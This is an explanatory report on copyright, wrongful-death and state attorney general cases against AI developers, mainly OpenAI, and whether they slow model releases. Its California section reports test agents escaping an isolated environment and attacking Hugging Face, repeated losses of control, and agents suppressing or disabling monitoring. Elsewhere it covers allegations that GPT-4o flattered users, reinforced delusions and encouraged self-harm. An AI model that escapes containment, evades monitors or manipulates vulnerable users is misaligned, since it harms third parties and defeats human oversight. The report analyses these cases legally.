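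No court has ruled yet on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. The Times' case is one of more than a dozen suits grouped before Judge Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the issue without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US government supports the developers and told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

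*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. At $750 in damages per work, the total would be $8.1 billion. It could be much lower, because the law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and OpenAI can argue that a whole newspaper issue is a compilation.

Stein might also distinguish between training and what ChatGPT does afterwards. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, argued in its brief that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, Rijo reports. If Stein agreed, OpenAI might have to restrict that feature of ChatGPT or license the content it uses, but could keep selling the underlying models.

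### The music publishers' suits against Anthropic

A group of music publishers has come closer to controlling what a frontier model does. They sued Anthropic in October 2023 over about 500 works and asked for a preliminary injunction. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement on part of this request, under which Anthropic would keep the filters that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics and apply similar ones to future models.

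The publishers also wanted to stop Anthropic from training new models on their lyrics, but Lee refused in March 2025. She found the request too vague, since nobody knew how many songs it would eventually cover, and she was not persuaded that the publishers would suffer irreparable harm. Anthropic changed its product by adding the filters, or at least made a binding promise to keep them, but it did not have to postpone a release.

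Some of the publishers filed a second suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs that they said Anthropic had taken from pirate sites. Music Business Worldwide puts the possible damages at more than $3 billion, which is the maximum of $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. Anthropic took in $3 billion about every 16 days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Whether a court can order a model destroyed

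The US Copyright Act allows a judge, in a final judgment, to order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. A plaintiff who wants a model destroyed must show that the training was not fair use, and that the model is itself an infringing copy or a means of making one. Even then, the judge may choose a milder remedy, such as damages or a filter.

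Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled on a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as quoted in the newsletter AI Humanist. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, about versions of the generator that reproduced its watermark. The court did not decide whether Stability's training was lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim during the trial for lack of evidence that the training happened in Britain. The newsletter wrongly describes the decision as finding the training lawful.

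A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in its answers, and held the company liable for damages.

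The Munich order is the closest any of these courts has come to removing a model. OpenAI can filter lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, but they would remain in the model, so strict compliance might mean retraining the model or withdrawing it from Germany. The court did not order a withdrawal, and OpenAI, which disagreed with the ruling, kept ChatGPT available there.

The two decisions rest partly on different evidence. GEMA could show that a language model reproduced specific texts, whereas the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored no images. An American court might accept the Munich court's view and still allow the model. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and still found the training to be fair use.

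American regulators have required companies to delete models under laws other than copyright. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models that it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Everalbum was a small company with a specialised product, and a judge would hesitate longer to order the deletion of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. A destruction order might also come after the developer has already replaced the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4, its leading model when the Times sued, from ChatGPT in April 2025 for its own reasons.

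### Whether a coming listing makes companies settle

A company that plans to go public appears to have a reason to settle. Bruce Barcott, who writes AI Humanist, argued in November 2025 that OpenAI would have to disclose the risk from its copyright suits to investors, who dislike liabilities of unknown size. A settlement would replace that uncertainty with a fixed sum. Barcott also noted that each court victory for a developer lowers the amount that the others expect to lose, which could weaken the pressure to settle.

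The timing of Anthropic's settlement does not fit the first argument well. Anthropic settled 14 weeks before the trial date and nine months before it submitted its draft registration. Barcott writes that investors' fear of bankruptcy contributed, but gives no source. The certified class and the trial date are enough to explain the settlement without a listing. Anthropic later began the listing process without settling either of the music publishers' suits.

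OpenAI is a better test, and so far it has done the opposite of what Barcott recommended. Three months after submitting its draft listing papers, it was asking Stein for a ruling against the Times and the authors. Companies evidently buy licences whether or not they have a listing ahead of them. OpenAI has signed licences with other publishers, including The Washington Post in April 2025, but it had been making such deals since 2023. Amazon, listed since 1997, agreed in May 2025 to pay the Times to use its articles in AI products.

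The reply that favourable rulings reduce the pressure to settle has more support, but a ruling does this only for the claims it disposes of. Anthropic settled two months after it won on training because the victory did not cover the pirated library. OpenAI has no comparable ruling of its own yet, but it can cite the two California decisions and the government's support, which make settling less urgent.

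Two smaller music-generation companies, Udio and Suno, made the settlements that changed products most. Neither was about to list. Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they made. In November, Suno settled with Warner Music and agreed to limit downloads to paying users and to retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones in 2026. Both companies needed the record labels' catalogues for their next products, so the labels had more bargaining power over them than a novelist has over Anthropic.

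## Private suits over deaths and psychological harm

Bereaved families have less bargaining power than record labels because they own nothing an AI company needs for its next product. Even so, after families sued them, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, and OpenAI added parental controls and age checks to ChatGPT. No court ordered these changes, and there is no sign that either company held back a new model because of the suits.

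### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, spent months talking to these characters and died by suicide in February 2024. On 22 October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. She alleged that they had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it and released it without adequate safeguards or warnings. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability (a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning).

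The defendants asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects books and films. That defence could have shielded every chatbot developer from suits like Garcia's. Judge Anne Conway rejected it on 21 May 2025, at least for now (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech (Legal Newsline). But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive those words (AM 590 The Answer, article of the same title as Payne's).

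Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed most of the others. The product liability claims could proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

This preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. The free-speech group FIRE called her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No appeals court will review the ruling, because Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, along with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. By then, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors had been in force for six weeks.

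### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines alleged that ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, had drawn Adam away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not ended them.

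The Raines also alleged that OpenAI had cut safety testing short to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before a Google event. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its court filing that November, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury could accept both points and still find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

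OpenAI also says its protections keep improving. In October 2025, it reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental health conversations by 65% to 80% in its own tests. It also estimated that 0.15% of users each week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

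### How much credit the suits deserve

| Change | Related suit | Date of change | Company's stated reason | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces suicide-prevention notices | *Garcia*, 22 October 2024 | 22 October 2024 | Users' safety | Press coverage |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | *Garcia*, 22 October 2024 | Announced 29 October 2025, in force by 25 November | News reports, regulators' questions and doubts about how such chat affects teenagers | Other families' suits, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing, a California law and a Senate bill |
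| ChatGPT gets parental controls | *Raine*, 26 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Support for families, on which work had already begun | Letters from attorneys general, the federal inquiry and the Senate hearing |
| ChatGPT starts estimating users' ages | *Raine*, 26 August 2025 | Announced 16 September 2025, introduced from January 2026 | Teenagers need more protection than adults | The same as for parental controls |
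| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | *Raine* and later suits | 13 February 2026 | Few users still chose it | Protests from users who wanted to keep it |

The under-18 ban is the largest of these changes because it stopped minors from chatting with characters, which is Character.AI's main activity. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and adults could chat as before. The company said minors were less than 10% of its users.

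Garcia's suit probably contributed to the ban, but it does not explain the timing. Character.AI let teenagers keep chatting for a year after she sued, and for five months after Conway's ruling. Political pressure then grew quickly. On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies about their chatbots' effects on children. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee five days later. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

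The California law required safeguards for minors but not a ban, so Character.AI's ban went further than it had to. The company's explanation mentioned regulators and the press, but Garcia's lawsuit had helped bring the problem to their attention, and more families had sued since. The suits are best seen as one source of the political pressure, and no one can say whether Character.AI would have acted without them.

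The link between *Raine* and the parental controls is closer. OpenAI announced its plans for the controls on the day the Raines sued, and introduced them 34 days later. It said it had meant to describe its plans after a later update, but decided to share more right away because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. The suit and its publicity therefore seem to have brought the announcement forward. They are less likely to have produced the whole idea, since OpenAI said the work was already under way.

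OpenAI also had a reason to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed for its restructuring. On 5 September, they wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots. On 16 September, hours before Matthew Raine testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia, OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages. A blocked restructuring was a much larger risk to OpenAI than a single family's damages claim.

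The Raines had asked for stronger measures than OpenAI adopted: mandatory age verification, parental consent, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. To use OpenAI's parental controls, a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age.

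These checks delayed one feature. Altman had said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, but OpenAI postponed this to 2026 and said it wanted to improve its age estimates first. OpenAI kept releasing new models, including GPT-5.1, which came out six days after seven more plaintiffs or families sued over ChatGPT in November 2025.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Plaintiffs have criticised GPT-4o more than any other model. The anonymous plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a stalking case, alleges in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no". Doe says that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in its 2022 guidelines to refuse harmful requests and reject false premises, but had replaced these rules with instructions to stay in the conversation by the time GPT-4o launched. She also says that the model's memory and humanlike manner deepened users'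 attachment to it.

OpenAI had accepted part of this criticism before the Raines sued. In April 2025, after users complained, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too flattering, and it went back to an earlier version.

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they felt attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. *Raine* was filed later, so it cannot have been the original reason for retiring the model.

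On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of its newer models. It removed three other older models on the same day, which supports the view that the removal was routine. OpenAI also had a legal reason to remove GPT-4o, because any further conversation with it could have led to another claim. But the company did not cite the lawsuits, and developers could still use versions of GPT-4o in their own products afterwards.

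When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users could switch immediately to GPT-5.2, which had been available for two months and was already ChatGPT's main model. The withdrawal removed a product that some users loved and some plaintiffs considered dangerous, but it did not slow the deployment of frontier models. Retiring an old model may even help a company deploy new ones by freeing computing power and staff.

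Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT may have made it safer if the newer models handle distress better, but it did not end the lawsuits. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after the removal. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation that represents them. OpenAI had also introduced age estimates and parental controls before he died. If the family's account is right, neither these measures nor the newer models were enough to protect him.

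### The stalking case and other later suits

In a suit filed on 9 April 2026, Doe alleges that GPT-4o strengthened her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, but an employee restored it the next day. She says she reported him to OpenAI that November and that the company promised to act but did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and Doe sued when he was about to leave a mental health facility.

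OpenAI responded that it had suspended the relevant accounts and continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people to real-world support, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

Four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. It required OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May and give Doe's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but Doe says she had reported it to the company in November.

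This narrow order affected one user, cost OpenAI almost nothing and left the model available to everyone else.

Doe also wants much broader orders, in addition to damages. She asks the court to make OpenAI:

- stop ChatGPT from providing unlicensed therapy or producing clinical-style assessments of identifiable people
- prevent it from reinforcing delusions or presenting a user's accusations as expert findings
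- warn users about psychological dependency and other risks
- restrict dangerous users, act on credible reports of abuse and keep records of earlier safety flags
- accept independent monitoring and regular audits.

None of these would require OpenAI to withdraw a model or delay the next one. A literal ban on reinforcing delusions could still delay a release, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never reinforce one. A judge would more likely require reasonable precautions, which OpenAI could add to a model already on sale. The audits would affect release dates only if the auditor had to approve each model in advance, and Doe does not ask for that.

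Other plaintiffs are suing over violence against third parties. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleged that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia. This was the first wrongful death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide, according to the estate's lawyers at Edelson PC (2026). The firm also represents families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The families allege that about 12 OpenAI employees saw an imminent risk in the shooter's messages months earlier, but managers overruled them. Edelson PC says OpenAI banned the account without telling the police, and the shooter opened another.

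In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts disagree, OpenAI may have to hire more reviewers and report more users to the police. This would make ChatGPT more expensive to run and reduce its users' privacy, but OpenAI could make these changes without delaying a model's release.

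Some suits concern medical advice. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In October 2026, four more people or families sued OpenAI over psychological harm or death, and others brought a proposed class action over its collection of children's data. Eight states sued in the same week, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

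### No verdict yet

As far as is publicly known, none of these private suits over chatbots has reached trial. *Garcia* settled before trial. On 3 February 2026, a California judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused them all (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination prevents inconsistent rulings and repeated work, but it meant the Raines had to wait for families who had sued later.

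In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the lawyers who would lead the cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 suits. The estate of Adams's son is also suing OpenAI in a related federal case, which may move separately. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that suit for the California cases, according to Daily Journal.

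An important dispute in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it is a product, the families can win some claims by proving that a defective design caused the harm, even if OpenAI was not careless. Otherwise, they can still sue for negligence but must prove carelessness. Either way, they must prove causation, which will be hard where the person had been ill or suicidal before using ChatGPT.

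OpenAI cannot count on juries to reject such claims. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against social media companies for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

Losing a case over ChatGPT's design would mainly give OpenAI a reason to change how its models respond to vulnerable users. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI rushed testing could affect release dates more. If a jury awarded large damages because OpenAI had cut testing short to beat Google, the company would have a financial reason to test its next models for longer, even without a court order.

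## State attorneys general against OpenAI

An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can sue OpenAI on behalf of the public, whereas a family that sues has to show that ChatGPT harmed a particular person. Attorneys general can also sometimes block a company's plans without suing. In 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, and they used that leverage to protect an OpenAI committee's power to halt model releases. The committee's chair has since testified that the committee delayed several releases. Ten states sued OpenAI in 2026, but no court is yet publicly known to have ordered the company to change anything in those cases.

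### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure in October 2024, when the company intended to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. In October 2025, both states agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

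The most important commitment for deployment is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It lets the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, require measures to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware obtained the same commitment in almost the same words.

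These agreements give the power to stop a release to the committee, not to either attorney general, and they don't set a level of risk at which the committee must act. If OpenAI overrode the committee, California could take the company to San Francisco Superior Court, which handles disputes under the state's agreement. California would have a much weaker case if the committee reviewed a dangerous model and let it through.

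Other terms give the committee some independence. When the for-profit's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit must give the committee "an effective approval right" over such decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all of the for-profit's board meetings. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

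The committee's power to halt releases predates the agreements with the two states. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the California agreement refers to the power as one that the committee "has and will continue to have". Before the agreements, OpenAI's board could have abolished the power without telling anyone. Now the company has to notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, and would risk a lawsuit if it took the power away.

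### Whether the committee has used its power

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, in Musk's trial against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that it had asked many other times for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that monitors the agreements.

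This is good evidence that the committee delayed some of OpenAI's model releases, but weaker evidence that the attorneys general slowed anything. The public does not know which models were delayed, by how long or why, and some of the delays may have come before the states' agreements. Any delays after October 2025 were probably short, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within about six months of the restructuring.

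Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

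California's agreement with OpenAI can end only if both sides consent in writing, which is a legal obstacle to reopening it. But Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing important, and he reserved all his rights. The best argument for reopening the agreement would therefore be that OpenAI misled him in 2025. Evidence that it handled a later incident badly would help less, unless the incident exposed a problem that OpenAI had hidden from him.

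The agreement does not prevent California from suing OpenAI over other matters. Florida, which had no part in the negotiations, sued first.

### Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. Uthmeier accuses them of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public.

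The deception claim is mostly about advertising. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as reliable for everything from farm management to health care, and as safe for teenagers, without disclosing in its advertisements that the chatbot makes mistakes. He cites a study by broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. He also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it.

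Uthmeier wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. Company officers are not normally liable for everything their company does, but they can be liable for wrongs they personally took part in. Because Altman makes many of OpenAI's launch decisions, a judgment against him might affect them more than a fine on the company would. The effect would be smaller if OpenAI or an insurer paid on his behalf.

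Florida wants damages, an injunction against the alleged practices in the state, and an order to end the nuisance. OpenAI could fix much of the alleged deception by rewriting its advertisements and adding warnings. The nuisance claim could affect deployment more because Uthmeier objects to the "careless introduction of ChatGPT" itself. A judge who agreed could require stronger protections before OpenAI offered a new model in Florida. OpenAI would then have to choose whether to treat Florida differently or make the change everywhere.

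OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. It also said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to Action News Jax. Florida prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the Florida State University gunman, according to the Florida Attorney General.

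### Forty-two states investigate, and eight more sue

Less than two weeks after Florida sued, news broke that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI together. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), New York served a subpoena on 12 June for documents about advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and OpenAI's models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

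The investigation became public days after OpenAI confidentially submitted its draft listing papers, but the filing is unlikely to have prompted it, because 42 states would have needed longer than that to organise an investigation. Like the copyright suits, the investigation could still make investors warier of a listing, though Altman cited safety work when he ruled out a listing in 2026.

Attorneys general can subpoena a company's documents, but they have to go to court to change its product against its will. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, and that it has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into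 ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

These allegations resemble the families' claims, and the same changes would address many of them. The states have more power than the families to obtain those changes because a settlement with several states could set one standard for much of the country. OpenAI could probably meet that standard without delaying its next model, just as it introduced parental controls without delaying one.

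### California sues over testing

Bonta's suit is different because it concerns what OpenAI does before it releases a model. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

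A coalition of attorneys general then told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. No court order backed the demand. Bonta announced his own investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

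In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but removes them during experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

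Bonta also alleges that such failures were common. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been minor or still under investigation, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid anything serious. Outsiders cannot easily judge, and Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give him details. He describes its response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Discovery in the lawsuit gives him another way to get the documents.

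### The two legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that any particular customer believed a false statement or lost money because of it. So if Bonta shows that OpenAI's public assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring were misleading, he can use them against the company.

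His public nuisance claim is less certain. Nuisance law developed around physical hazards such as blocked roads and polluted water, though California courts have applied it to products. In one case, a judge ordered three manufacturers to pay for removing lead paint from homes, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta would have to persuade the court that the risk of escaped AI agents substantially and unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, even those of people whom no agent has yet affected.

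Bonta asks for an order that stops the alleged unlawful practices and abates the nuisance. He also seeks civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI does not sell its internal tests, although it sells models developed with their help.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company told reporters that since the attack it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

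Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it calls OpenAI's incident arguably the worst. But a company usually cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors did the same. The argument is more useful when a judge decides what remedy to order, because strict rules for OpenAI alone would favour rivals with similar problems.

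### Whether a judge could act before trial

Press reports of Bonta's suit mention no request for a preliminary injunction. In California, a plaintiff normally asks for one in a separate motion, which Bonta could still file.

Bonta would have an advantage over the private plaintiffs who have sought such orders in federal court. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 California Supreme Court decision, if a government will probably win under a law that expressly allows injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions, and California used it to obtain one against Uber before trial in 2020.

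OpenAI could overcome the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge would then have to weigh the actual harm to each side. A complete halt to testing would probably meet that standard, since OpenAI could not responsibly release new models without testing them. OpenAI would find it much harder to show grave harm from an order to monitor every test and report escapes to the state.

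OpenAI also has a good argument that an injunction is unnecessary. Courts issue injunctions to prevent future violations, so they want evidence that the conduct is likely to happen again. In August, almost three months before Bonta sued, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. But Bonta can point to OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally could, according to Boone, suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He can also cite research OpenAI published in November, which found that more capable models were harder to supervise.

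### From $400,000 to billions

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and Bonta is seeking it from both defendants. The total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, puts the number of actions the agents took during the attack at about 17,600, one of several numbers a court could in theory use.

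| What the judge counts | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed | 53 | $265,000 |
| All incidents of lost control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Days, if OpenAI misled the public for a year | 365 | $1.8 million |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Actions those agents took | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Consumers whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $5 billion |

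California courts have no single method of counting violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the sellers' misrepresentations, however many each person heard. In 1979, an appeals court counted at least one violation for a newspaper advertisement, plus one for each person who read or responded to it, and held that the newspaper's total circulation was not enough to establish that number.

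Later courts have looked for a way of counting violations that produces a reasonable total. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a penalty of $6.8 million against the online retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had counted days rather than the huge number of shoppers who visited the site. In 2022, another appeals court approved $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 deceptive communications.

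If Bonta proves only that OpenAI's tests were unsafe, violations would naturally be counted by incident, and the maximum penalty would be about $400,000. That is roughly half a millionth of the company's $852 billion valuation. He could seek far more for misleading statements, but to reach billions he would have to show that at least several hundred thousand people saw them. Most ChatGPT users have probably never read what OpenAI publishes about its test environments. Statements it made directly to customers would be easier to count.

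A judge, not a jury, would set the penalty. The judge can choose any amount up to $2,500 per violation and must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the conduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth. OpenAI's size therefore supports a higher penalty per violation, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total.

If the count is low, only the injunction could change OpenAI's behaviour. A $400,000 payment would be negligible for the company and would not require it to run its next test differently, whereas an injunction would. Each violation of an injunction can bring a penalty of up to $6,000, with every day of a continuing violation counted separately, and a judge can also hold the company in contempt. The daily penalties would still be small for OpenAI, but a judge with continuing authority over its tests could impose stricter conditions if it broke the first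 ones.

### How an order about testing could delay a release

California has given the court little reason to take ChatGPT off the market, because Bonta accepts that OpenAI tries to protect the public in its released models. The case is more likely to affect the next model, which OpenAI has to train and test before release. An order suspending either activity could delay the launch even if existing products stayed on sale. Complying with an order to improve monitoring would take computing power and staff time, but would delay a release only if OpenAI could not make the improvements while continuing other work.

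A badly written order could also make releases less safe. Developers remove safeguards in some tests to learn what a model could do if someone got around them. If a court made such tests very expensive, OpenAI might run fewer and learn less about a model before releasing it. A sensible order would regulate where and how the company tests dangerous abilities without discouraging the tests.

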